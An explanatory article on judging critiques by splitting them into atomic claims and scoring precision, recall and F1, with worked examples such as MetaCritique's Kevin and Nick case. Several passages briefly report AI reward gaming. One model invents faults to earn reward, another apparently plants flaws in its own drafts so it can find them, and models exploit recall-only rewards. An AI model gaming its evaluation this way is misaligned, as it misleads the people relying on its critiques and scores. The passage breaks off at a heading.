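# Scoring critiques by splitting them into atomic claims: precision, recall and their errors

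## Why critiques are scored claim by claim

A critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work and, often, how to fix it. The work can be a chatbot's answer, a scientific paper or a computer program, and the critic can be a person or a language model. Claim-level scoring is one way to measure how good a critique is, a task researchers call meta-evaluation. A grader, usually a language model (the grading model), splits the critique into atomic claims, the smallest statements that still make sense on their own, and checks them one at a time. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the important claims that the critique covers.

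### A small example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the Moon has phases and how much time passes between full moons. The chatbot answers that the Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon, and that the cycle takes 35 days. Both statements are wrong. A correct answer, the *reference answer*, is that the Sun lights one half of the Moon, that people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon orbits the Earth, and that the cycle takes about 29.5 days.

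A critique that missed nothing, the *reference critique*, would raise two points, one about the cause and one about the length. Those two points contain four atomic claims:

1. The Earth's shadow does not cause the phases.
2. The phases come from how much of the lit half is visible from Earth.
3. The cycle does not take 35 days.
4. The cycle takes about 29.5 days.

Three critics look at the chatbot's answer. Ana writes only that the cycle does not take 35 days. Ben correctly writes that the Earth's shadow does not produce the phases and that they depend on how much of the Moon's lit half people can see. He adds that 35 days is wrong, that the right figure is 25 days, and that the Earth's shadow never reaches the Moon. The last two claims are false (the shadow does reach the Moon, during a lunar eclipse). Cleo writes that 35 days is wrong and that the right figure is 25.

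A rater marking each critique out of 7 might well give Ana and Ben a 5 each, even though Ana's critique is true but skips half the problem and Ben's is nearly complete but unsafe to rely on. Anyone who sees only the marks can't tell which critique has which fault. If Cleo gets a 3, readers can tell that her critique was rated lower, but not that it is both partly false and badly incomplete.

### Precision, recall and F1

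The terms come from information retrieval, the study of search. If a search returns 10 documents of which 6 are relevant, and the collection holds 12 relevant documents, then precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/12. For a critique, claims take the place of documents:

- critique precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique
- critique recall = claims of the reference critique that the scored critique states or implies / all claims of the reference critique

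"Implies" here means entailment, so if the critique is true, the reference claim must be true as well. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

| Critic | True claims | Precision | Reference claims covered | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Cleo | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

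An ordinary average would give Ana 0.63. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number, so a critic cannot score well by making only one safe remark, or by listing every possible fault in the hope that some are real.

In a search, the same 6 documents are the numerator of both fractions. For critiques, the numerators are different because the two fractions count claims from two different texts. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a comparison of AI and human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers, notes that several AI comments may match a single human one. The study also uses a narrower definition of precision, which counts an AI comment only if it matches some human reviewer's concern, so a true criticism that no human raised lowers the score.

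F1 is also a single number, and it can hide much of what an overall rating hides. On a benchmark of peer reviews that Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 reached 93.81% precision and 26.55% recall, while Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 53.35% and 37.65%. Their F1 scores are close, at about 41% and 44%, even though GPT-5.4 made few claims and was nearly always right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro found more and was wrong far more often. It is therefore useful to look at precision and recall as well as F1.

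### What overall marks hide in practice

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compare two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes no errors but raises only two minor quibbles. Which is better depends on what the reader needs, so the team asked raters separately whether a critique missed any severe problem, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques did better on the first two questions and worse on the last. Raters also gave an overall helpfulness score, but that score alone would have obscured the trade-off.

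Another shortcut is to grade critics by their verdict on the work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the faults in a mathematical proof and then mark the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. They rewarded it for coming close to an expert's mark, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right mark and inventing the faults. The team then trained a second model to check that the faults existed and justified the mark, and made its rating part of the reward. The average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the marks did not change, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. The size of that improvement should be treated with some caution, because the second model both supplied the reward and measured the gain.

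Peer review has the same difficulty, and its verdicts are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions independently. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kim's team instead asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Two reviews with the same recommendation could differ in how many of their criticisms are correct, significant and well supported.

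### Why anyone scores critics

Developers train models on critiques, and bad critiques make worse models. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, tested this by training a model on video captions and critiques by human experts, then repeating the training with deliberately damaged versions of the critiques. One of the model's tasks was to pick the better of two captions, where guessing gets 50%. With the original critiques it picked correctly 89.8% of the time. That fell to 47.1% when the critiques contained false points, to 56.6% when they lacked a necessary correction, and to 67.2% when they named errors without saying how to fix them. The first two kinds of damage overlap somewhat, since swapping a true correction for a false one also removes the true one. Missing fixes lower recall only if the reference critique lists the fixes as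 separate claims, as it does with claims 2 and 4 in the Moon example.

Models also use critiques to revise their answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models can improve the answers of stronger ones, but that low-quality critiques reduce the gain. In the proof-writing system of Shao and colleagues, revision can run for up to 16 rounds, and an invented fault may lead the model to change a step that was correct.

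The third use is to help people check work they cannot easily judge. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trains critics to help another model refine its answers, treats such critics as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that are hard even for humans. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review code in which their colleagues had planted bugs. The reviewers spent around fifty minutes on each program but caught fewer of the bugs than model critics did. Programmers who started from a model's critique wrote more complete critiques than programmers working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the model did by itself. An invented bug can mislead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

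These uses call for different kinds of critic. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that when OpenAI uses automatic checks to train a code-writing model, it wants to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts false alarms. When an automatic reviewer comments on engineers' code, avoiding false alarms matters more, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. The team would rather miss some bugs than lose the engineers' trust. To make this choice, a developer needs separate precision and recall scores, because an overall mark combines them.

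### Ancestors: summaries and biographies

People scored texts by counting small units of content before AI critics existed. At the Document Understanding Conference, which compared systems for summarising text, judges used to take one human summary as the model and estimate what percentage of each of its units another summary expressed. This worked badly. People agreed with their own earlier judgement in only 82% of cases, and some human-written summaries scored as low as 0.1 out of 1.

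The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* in 2004, is based on the idea that no single best summary exists. Annotators collect several human summaries of the same material and look for content that recurs. Each recurring piece, no bigger than a clause, is a summary content unit, and its weight is the number of summaries that express it. For example, four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing all reported that two Libyans had been officially accused, so that unit has weight 4. Three of them gave the year of the indictment, 1991, so that unit has weight 3.

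A summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose there are two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best possible four-unit summary has a total weight of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that no human summary contains has a total of 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10, so it scores 10/14, or 0.71. In Nenkova and Passonneau's data, scores became stable only with five or more human summaries per text, which is a lot of writing.

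Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) simplified the procedure in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They wrote out the facts of one reference summary as atomic content units, and annotators then marked whether a new summary contained each unit. The basic score is recall, the number of units found divided by the number of units written. Because each decision is so small, annotators agreed more often than in earlier collections (0.75, against 0.66 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also conceded that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible, and critique scoring has the same problem.

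In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write short biographies, then split each biography into atomic facts and checked every fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in a ChatGPT biography. This score measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise it by writing less. One of their examples, a biography of Mary I of England, has high precision but leaves out how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. Later methods for checking facts added recall, as Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) recount in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*.

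*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined precision and recall to score critiques. Its method, MetaCritique, measures precision on atomic claims from the critique being scored and recall on atomic claims from a reference critique. GPT-4 writes the reference critique, splits both critiques into claims and checks the claims.

### What changes when the text is a critique

An encyclopedia is enough to check most claims in a biography, but a critique is about another text. To check the claim "the answer never mentions sunlight", the grading model has to read the chatbot's answer. To check "the cycle takes 25 days", it needs to know about the Moon. Many claims require both, so the grading model usually gets the question, the chatbot's answer and a reference answer.

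Critiques also contain a lot of opinion and advice. In *Argument Mining for Understanding Peer Reviews* (2019), Hua, Nikolov and colleagues split 400 reviews of machine learning papers into 10,386 statements. Only 36.5% were facts, while 38.3% were evaluations, such as praise for "nice results", and 18% were requests, for instance to compare with other methods. The mix also depends on the critic. In *PeerReveal* (2026), AI-written reviews average 18.3 evaluations and 4.5 constructive suggestions each, while human reviews average 6.9 evaluations and 7.2 suggestions.

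FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and Min and colleagues warn against using it where facts are nuanced or debatable. Much of what critics write is nuanced or debatable, such as "the experiments are too small." Anyone scoring critiques has to decide what would make such claims true, or drop them and score only the rest.

Finally, omissions matter more in a critique than in a biography. A biography that skips a minor prize is still a fair account of a life, but when a critic does not mention a fault, readers tend to assume that there is none. Ana's readers may then wrongly believe that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the Moon. Trębacz and colleagues see the same danger in code review, where teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe.

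## The MetaCritique procedure, with a worked example

MetaCritique takes a question, a model's answer, and a critique of that answer, and computes a precision, a recall and an F1 score for the critique. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grading model throughout. They call the critique being scored the "hypothesis critique" and an atomic claim an Atomic Information Unit (AIU).

### The steps

1. The grading model answers the question itself. The result is the reference answer.
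2. It writes its own critique of the original answer. The result is the reference critique.
3. It splits the reference critique into n atomic claims.
4. It splits the scored critique into m atomic claims.
5. It labels each of the m claims true or false. This is the precision task.
6. It takes each of the n reference claims and decides whether the scored critique states or implies it. This is the recall task.

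Precision is then the share of the m claims labelled true, recall is the share of the n reference claims covered, and F1 combines the two as before.

Every claim counts equally. Sun's team would prefer to measure how much correct information a critique contains, but they consider that impossible to measure directly, so they count claims instead.

The first two steps are optional. According to PyPI's *Evaluate the Quality of Critique*, the documentation for the team's software package, users must supply the question, the answer and the critique, and can add their own reference answer and reference critique. Steps 1 to 3 do not use the critique being scored, so one set of references can be used for every critic of the same answer.

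Steps 5 and 6 account for most of the work because each claim gets its own prompt. In Sun and colleagues' data, a model-written critique contains 8.1 claims on average and a reference critique 7.0, so scoring one critique takes about 15 checks. They put the cost of scoring 100 critiques at about $50 in GPT-4 fees.

### What the grading model sees

The grading model does not see all the texts at every step:

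| Task | Texts in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Write the reference answer | Question | An answer |
| Write the reference critique | Question, original answer | A critique |
| Extract claims | One critique | A list of claims |
| Precision task | Question, original answer, reference answer, one claim from the scored critique | Reasoning, then true or false |
| Recall task | Scored critique, one claim from the reference critique | Reasoning, then true or false |

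GPT-4 writes the reference critique without seeing the reference answer, so the two can disagree. Suppose the reference answer implies that the original answer is wrong, but the reference critique says it is right. No critic can then get full marks for both precision and recall, because calling the answer right is a false claim, and calling it wrong misses a claim in the reference critique.

The extraction prompt calls for all "check-worthy" claims, each in one short sentence that makes sense on its own, and includes four demonstrations. In one, a critic objects to an answer that recommends flour for sweetening bread, and writes that "dusting it onto the bread" would not help. The extracted claim replaces "it" with "flour", since the grading model will see the claim without the sentences around it. In another, the list of claims omits the critic's passing remark that the answer is otherwise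 adequate. Extraction therefore involves some selection, although the instructions do not define "check-worthy".

In the precision task, the grading model first identifies the information it needs and then reasons to a label. Sun's team tells it to trust the question most, treating it as always correct, then the reference answer, which it is warned may contain flaws, and the original answer least.

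The question can take precedence over the reference answer because it often contains the source material. In one demonstration, the question includes a news story and asks for a summary. The story reports that Biggin Hill Airport wants longer opening hours, and it quotes the airport's director, William Curtis. The demonstration labels the claim that Curtis wants longer hours as false, because the story attributes the wish to the airport. That is a strict reading, since Curtis runs the airport and argues for the extension.

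When the question does not settle whether a claim is true, the grading model must rely on its own knowledge and the reference answer. In the Moon example, if the reference answer gives the cycle as 27.3 days, the time the Moon takes to orbit the Earth relative to the stars, the grading model might mark the correct figure of 29.5 days as false. Preparing a reference answer in advance still seems worthwhile, because GPT-4 labelled claims less accurately when it had to produce the answer and the label in one step.

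The grading model labels a claim true if it is a factual statement or if the other texts state or imply it, and false otherwise. Opinions must also be labeled true or false. In one demonstration, the claim is that an answer about a dog on a slope "provides a clear and concise explanation". The claim is labeled false because the explanation leaves out that the dog is going down, not up. The grading model has no tools, so it cannot run a program to check whether a critic has found a real bug, and Sun's team left code generation out of its data.

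The recall task requires much less context. The grading model receives only the scored critique and one reference claim, and decides whether the claim follows from the critique. The prompt labels the scored critique "reference text", although it is not the reference critique. In one demonstration, a critic's complaint that a summary lacks details such as the victim's age covers the claim that an accurate summary should give the age. In another, a critic's request for a more concise answer does not cover a claim that the answer needs more detail.

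In the recall task, the grading model does not check whether the reference claim is true. If GPT-4 made a mistake in the reference critique, a critic that doesn't repeat it loses recall.

### Kevin and Nick

Sun's team illustrates the method with a fill-in-the-blank question. Kevin is "far more physically versatile than Nick" because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the model has to fill in which one. The right answer is Nick, but the model chose Kevin, even though its explanation described Kevin as healthy and Nick as injured and in bed.

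Vicuna-33B, an open model, wrote the critique. It accepted the answer as correct and asked only for a better justification. GPT-4 split the critique into seven claims, which appear here in slightly shortened form:

| Claim in Vicuna-33B's critique | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. The answer is correct. | False |
| 2. The justification is not clear. | True |
| 3. The justification could be improved. | True |
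| 4. The justification should focus on Kevin being versatile because he is uninjured. | False |
| 5. Kevin can perform various activities. | True |
| 6. Nick is injured and confined to bed. | True |
| 7. The explanation should be clearer and more concise. | True |

Precision is 5/7, or 0.71. The grading model judged the first claim false, reasoning that the reference answer is Nick and the original answer is Kevin, so the original answer is wrong. The paper does not print the reasoning for the other six. The fourth claim is probably false because the blank is about the injured person, so a good justification would focus on Nick.

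Two of the five true claims, that Kevin can do various activities and that Nick is in bed, repeat facts from the original answer. The other three are versions of one complaint, that the explanation should be better. The complaint is fair, since the explanation contradicts the option the model chose, but Vicuna-33B's critique does not identify the contradiction. A reader could believe all five true claims and still think that the answer is Kevin.

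The critique's precision is about average despite its wrong verdict, because the verdict is only one of its seven claims. When human annotators labelled 200 model-written critiques, the mean precision was 71%. Sun's team also rated whole critiques on a scale from 1 to 7, where a critique with the wrong verdict should get a 2.

The reference critique contains five claims:

| Claim in the reference critique | Covered by Vicuna-33B? |
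|---|---|
| 1. The original answer is incorrect. | No |
| 2. The correct answer is Nick. | No |
| 3. The question implies that an injured person in bed is less versatile. | Yes |
| 4. The model seems to have misunderstood the context. | No |
| 5. The model should interpret the question correctly before answering. | Yes |

Recall is 2/5, or 0.40. All three misses come from the wrong verdict, since a critic who thinks the answer is correct has no reason to name another option or suspect a misunderstanding. The same mistake therefore accounts for one incorrect claim in precision and three missed claims in recall.

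The third reference claim follows fairly naturally from Vicuna-33B's remarks about Kevin and Nick. The fifth is harder to defend. Vicuna-33B judged the answer correct and suggested explaining it more clearly, which does not imply that the model should have read the question more carefully. Because there are only five reference claims, a "no" from the grading model here would have lowered recall from 2/5 to 1/5 and F1 from 0.51 to 0.31.

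### The F1 score in the paper is wrong

With P = 5/7 and R = 2/5, F1 = 2PR/(P + R) works out as follows:

- PR = 5/7 × 2/5 = 2/7
- P + R = 25/35 + 14/35 = 39/35
- F1 = 2 × 2/7 ÷ 39/35 = 20/39, or about 0.51

The paper's figure gives F1 as 10/39, or about 0.26. This is exactly half the correct value, so the calculation seems to omit the 2 in the F1 formula. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between them, but 0.26 is below both 0.71 and 0.40. The preprint and the published version both contain the error.

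The mistake does not seem to affect the paper's results. The formula in the text is correct, and so are the scores that can be recalculated. For example, when Sun's team pooled the claims from all the human-written critiques, precision was 87.61% and recall was 48.72%. The formula gives an F1 of 62.62%, as the paper reports.

The team also reports a lower F1 of 58.24% for the same critiques, calculated by scoring each critique separately and averaging the scores. This method gives a critique with three claims the same weight as one with ten.

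### Why an extra true point costs nothing

The grading model uses the reference critique to score recall but not precision, so a critic is not penalized for making a true point that is missing from GPT-4's reference.

Suppose a second critic writes about the Kevin and Nick answer: "The explanation puts Nick in bed with an injury, so the answer should have been Nick." This critique contains two claims, one about the explanation and one about the right answer. Both are true, so precision is 1. The critic states that the answer should be Nick and implies that the original answer is wrong, so the critique covers two of the five reference claims, and recall is 2/5. F1 is 0.57.

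The remark about the explanation is the most useful observation anyone has made about this answer, but it matches nothing in the reference critique. If precision counted only claims that match the reference critique, the remark would lower the critic's score: precision would be 1/2 and F1 would drop to 0.44.

Still, 0.57 is not much higher than the 0.51 that Vicuna-33B's critique received with the wrong verdict. Both critiques cover two reference claims, and the method gives "the original answer is incorrect" the same weight as "the model should interpret the question correctly before answering". Giving the verdict extra weight would widen the gap between their scores.

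The rule also allows padding. If Vicuna-33B had added two more true but useless facts, such as that Kevin is not injured and that the question has two options, its precision would have risen to 7/9 and its F1 to 0.53. Recall would still be 2/5, so F1 could not exceed 0.57, the score of the short critique that got the answer right, however many such facts it added.

Some researchers prefer the narrower definition of precision, which counts only matches. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to compare two answers, critique both and pick the better one. They use a language model to extract the main arguments from this critique and from a human one, then calculate precision and recall from the overlap. The narrower definition suits their purpose because they want to reward a model for finding the main flaws, and a model can justify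 the right choice with a correct but trivial remark.

Wang and colleagues also considered using recall alone. They had labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grading model, recall over all arguments agreed with 46 of the labels, and F1 over the main arguments agreed with 45. They chose F1 anyway, partly because models tend to exploit a reward based only on recall.

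Whether matching is fair depends on how complete the reference is. If it contained every important point, matching would penalise only false and unimportant claims. Reviews of scientific papers are far less complete. Kim and colleagues found that only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms were also made by another human reviewer of the same paper. Experts in the study judged 82% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers to be correct, but a matching rule would count them all as errors.

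Kim's team therefore judges each AI criticism on its own merits, as Sun's does, but requires it to be significant and well supported as well as correct. To measure recall, Kim's team counts only the human criticisms that two experts both rated correct, significant and well supported, and checks how many of them the AI reviewer covers, whereas MetaCritique uses every claim that GPT-4 made.

Recall in MetaCritique therefore partly measures agreement with GPT-4. This is less of a problem when the critics are weaker models. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), for instance, used MetaCritique to compare several of them, and found that Mixtral's critiques were more comprehensive while those of the Command R models were more accurate. But a critic better than GPT-4 gets no credit in recall for faults that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 itself would have an unfair advantage as a critic.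 Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, left GPT-4's critiques unscored for this reason.

The same experiment gives a reason not to compare critics who worked on different answers. The team had GPT-3.5 draft a summary, criticise it and revise it, in one prompt or in three separate ones. Critiques from the single prompt averaged an F1 of 52%, against 25% for critiques from the separate prompts, yet the separate prompts led to better final summaries. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 deliberately put faults into its first draft when the prompt told it that it would have to find some later. Such faults are easy to find, and MetaCritique does not adjust for how hard an answer is to criticise.

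## What counts as one claim

A critique's precision depends partly on what the grader treats as one claim. GPT-4 found seven claims in Vicuna-33B's critique of the Kevin and Nick answer, but three of them were versions of one complaint. Counting that complaint once would leave five claims, three of them true, and lower precision from 0.71 to 0.60.

Sun and colleagues ask for claims that are indivisible, self-contained and worth checking, and other researchers add that a claim should be faithful to the text it came from. These four conditions sometimes conflict.

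### Four conditions

A claim is indivisible if no part of it could be true while another part is false. "The cycle does not take 35 days" meets this condition. "The cycle takes 25 days, not 35" does not, because the critic is right to reject 35 but wrong to propose 25, and one label can't cover both. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, give the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Even the shorter claim "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" can still be divided, since Babbage was a mathematician but was English.

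A claim is self-contained if a reader can understand it without the rest of the critique. For example, "The chatbot's figure of 35 days is wrong" is self-contained, but "It is wrong" is not.

A claim is faithful if it keeps the meaning and strength of what the critic said. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which looks for criticisms of scientific papers that rest on mistakes, gives an example of an unfaithful claim. A reviewer remarked that the researchers could have tried a cheaper method, and that the results would be interesting to see. A language model restated this as a claim that they *should* have tried it, which turned a suggestion into an accusation. After a round of checking, the model produced a faithful version, that the cheaper method would have been interesting to evaluate.

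A faithful claim can be false. If Ben writes that the cycle takes 25 days, the extracted claim has to keep the 25, because correcting it to 29.5 would hide Ben's mistake. A list of faithful claims can also be incomplete. If a grader extracts only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" from the sentence above, that claim is faithful, but the list omits his nationality and two of his professions. Wanner's team uses "coverage" for how complete the whole list is.

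The last condition, that a claim be worth checking, is the vaguest. "The cycle takes about 29.5 days" meets it on any reading, and "Let us now turn to the second part of the answer" does not. Background facts are borderline.

### "Sugar is sweet"

One of the worked examples in Sun and colleagues' extraction prompt is the critique of the answer that recommends flour for sweetening bread. The critic explains that flour is not sweet, names powdered sugar as the right answer, and adds that sugar is, of course, sweet. The model list that GPT-4 is supposed to imitate has four claims:

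1. The answer violates the common-sense principle that flour is not sweet.
2. Dusting flour onto the bread would not sweeten it.
3. The correct answer is to dust powdered sugar.
4. Sugar is sweet.

The fourth claim counts as much as the third, although it criticizes nothing and nobody would dispute it. If the critic had named the wrong remedy, precision would be 3/4 with the fact about sugar and 2/3 without it. Another example in the prompt has six claims about an answer that wrongly rejects sunlight. One identifies the error, one gives the right answer, and four describe how sunlight travels from the Sun to the Earth.

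Background facts can also distort recall. If the reference critique mentions that sugar is sweet, a critic who says only "use powdered sugar" may lose a quarter of the available recall for leaving out a fact every reader knows.

The team's own guidelines for judging extraction suggest the opposite. Human raters were to give full marks only if the list contained every salient claim and left out useless or redundant information. They gave GPT-4's lists average scores between 6.57 and 6.79 out of 7, so either GPT-4 left out most such information or the raters did not mind it.

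Whether background information counts as a claim also affects what the counts mean. In Sun and colleagues' data, human-written critiques contain 3.3 claims on average, less than half as many as model-written ones. The human critiques may contain less information, as the team infers, but the humans did not necessarily find fewer faults. A person who writes "use sugar, not flour" has found the same fault as a model that also explains the properties of sugar.

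Still, dropping all background claims would be a mistake, because some are false, such as Ben's statement that the Earth's shadow never reaches the Moon. A grader has to check background claims to know which are harmless. Ryu's team keeps them in the list but has annotators rate how trivial each one is, so that trivially true claims can receive zero weight.

### An attempt to ground the unit in logic

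Wanner and colleagues tried to give "indivisible" a firmer basis than a grader's sense of when to stop splitting. They drew on the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact is either that a thing has a property or that things stand in some relation. They also drew on event semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats an action as a thing with its own properties and relations.

Take the sentence "The authors tested the drug on mice in 2019." In event semantics, it says that there was an event *e* such that:

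testing(*e*) ∧ agent(*e*, the authors) ∧ theme(*e*, the drug) ∧ subjects(*e*, mice) ∧ time(*e*, 2019)

Each part of the formula either describes the event or relates it to one other thing. Each part translates back into a short English claim, such as "The test was on mice" or "The test took place in 2019." If the test took place in 2020, only the claim about the year is false.

The team rewrote 21 worked examples by hand in this style and included eight of them in the prompt for each sentence a language model had to split. They tested the method on biographies of 500 people written by 12 language models. It produced an average of 42.3 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, compared with about 32 for the prompt from FActScore and 20.0 for a prompt from another fact-checking project.

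Wanner's team treats a higher number of supported claims as a sign of better splitting. Counting only supported claims stops a method from raising its score by inventing facts, but the measure doesn't penalize splitting too finely. The team concedes that the best number for a given passage is hard to determine, because nobody has a correct list of claims to compare with.

Wanner's team also does not require claims to be independent of one another, only that the original sentence makes each one. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had a similar theory, did require the simplest statements to be independent, so that the truth of one never settles the truth of another. Colours are a problem for this requirement. If "this spot is red all over" is true, "this spot is blue" must be false, although neither statement seems to contain the other. Wittgenstein later abandoned the theory, partly for this reason.

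When claims aren't independent, one mistake can affect several of them, as Vicuna-33B's wrong verdict did. Splitting a critique more finely makes its claims easier to label, but a mistake that affects several claims is still only one piece of evidence about the critic.

Critiques are also harder to fit into this scheme than biographies. A biography mostly lists what a person was and did, while a critic often complains about what is missing. In "The authors tested the drug only on mice", the criticism is in the word "only", which rules out every other test subject, and no single property or relation expresses that. In his 1918 lectures, Russell added general facts and, with some hesitation, negative facts to the atomic ones.

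### The case for larger units

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) argues that the smallest statement is often the wrong thing to check. Suppose a grader extracts "Michael Jordan did not play for Chicago" from a critique of a biography of the computer scientist Michael Jordan. The claim can't be split further, but a model that looks it up will probably find the basketball player and mark it false.

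Their remedy is to add context under two conditions. The claim must stand alone (decontextuality), and it must contain as little added information as possible (minimality). "Michael Jordan, the computer scientist, did not play for Chicago" meets both. "Michael Jordan, the computer scientist who moved to Berkeley in 1997, did not play for Chicago" also stands alone, but if the year is wrong, a grader may reject a claim whose main point is true. The critic's precision would then fall because of a detail the extractor added.

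How much context a claim needs depends on what else the grading model is given. In MetaCritique's precision task, the prompt includes the question and the original answer, so "the figure of 35 days" is clear enough. A grader who searched the web for each claim would need to add that the figure refers to the Moon's phases.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) deal with two other problems in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, which presents a system called Claimify. It works through a text sentence by sentence, in three stages:

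1. **Selection.** A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It drops sentences that don't, and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for wording with more than one meaning and decides whether the context settles it. The standard is whether readers would be likely to agree on one interpretation. If they would not, the system extracts nothing from the sentence.
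3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into self-contained claims.

The criticism "The results on small images and videos are unreliable" may refer to all videos or only to small ones. If the critic has just discussed small videos, the context shows which is meant. Otherwise, most extractors would choose one reading without flagging the ambiguity, and the critic's score would depend on that choice. Claimify would instead leave the sentence out.

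That policy is sensible for fact-checking but less suitable for critiques. An author who cannot tell which videos the critic means cannot act on the criticism, so the ambiguity is a fault of the critique, and leaving the sentence out hides it. Selecting only verifiable facts does more harm, because it would discard the evaluations and requests that make up most of a typical peer review.

### Three units made for critiques

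Other researchers have designed units specifically for critiques. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) studies how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problem, and defines a claim as one problem that needs one fix. The extracting model, GPT-6 Luna, splits a long remark only if its parts need different fixes. It treats a cause and its consequence as one claim, as in "The assumption is too strong, so the bound is loose." Each claim comes with an exact quotation from the review, which makes faithfulness easier to check.

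*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to compare two chatbot answers and explain which is better. To evaluate the explanations, it uses GPT-5.5 to split them into evaluative claims. GPT-5.5 separates independent claims but counts a comparison on a single criterion as one claim, so "Answer B is clearer than Answer A" is one claim and "Answer B is clearer and more accurate" is two.

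Ryu and colleagues start with a larger unit, the review point, which is one weakness or question that makes sense on its own. They check a weakness as a whole if the reviewer gives no reasons for it. Otherwise, they reconstruct the reviewer's argument and check each premise, including unstated ones. They chose this approach after finding that people disagreed about weaknesses that mixed true and false premises or assumed something false without stating it.

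To reconstruct a reviewer's argument, a language model identifies the conclusion and the stated reasons, adds the missing premises and translates everything into formal logic. A program then tests whether the premises imply the conclusion, and the model compares the reconstruction with the reviewer's words. If either test fails, the model tries again, up to ten times. Annotators rated the faithfulness of the final versions at 4.47 out of 5, against 2.91 for reconstructions without these checks.

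The 422 arguments in their dataset produced 1,748 premises, or about four each. Some only complete the logic. For example, one reconstruction includes the premise that a paper which fails to provide insights on key questions lacks insights on key questions. Tautologies like this are one reason the team needs a rating for triviality.

### One critique, five counts

Suppose a critic compares the chatbot's answer about the Moon (Answer A) with another chatbot's (Answer B), and writes:

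> Answer A's figure of 35 days is wrong, because full moons are about 29.5 days apart. Answer B illustrates the phases with a lamp and a ball and Answer A has no illustration, so Answer B is clearer. Answer A should replace 35 days with 29.5.

The table shows how many claims the three sentences contain under each rule. The last column gives the precision if Answer A does have an illustration and is just as clear, which would make the second sentence wrong.

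| Unit | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property or relation (Wanner) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Premise (Ryu) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Short statement (Sun) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Comparison on one criterion (Li) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Problem with one fix (Gusev) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Splitting by properties and relations puts the lamp and the ball in separate claims. Splitting into short statements keeps them together, but "Answer A has no illustration" and "Answer B is clearer" are still two claims. Under Gusev's rule, the missing illustration and the lack of clarity are one problem, because adding an illustration would fix both. The critique's third sentence gives the fix for the problem in its first, so it doesn't add to the count.

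The premises differ from the other claims. The first sentence has four: Answer A gives 35 days, the cycle runs from one full moon to the next, full moons are about 29.5 days apart, and a figure that does not match the true length is wrong. The claim that Answer A's figure is wrong is the conclusion, so it is not on the list. "Answer B is clearer" is also a conclusion and is left out too, so only one of the seven premises is false. A grader who rejected any argument with a false premise would instead accept one of the two arguments.

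Another person could count the claims differently under the same rules. For example, Li and colleagues' prompt does not mention reasons, so a model might split the first sentence in two.

### Hard cases
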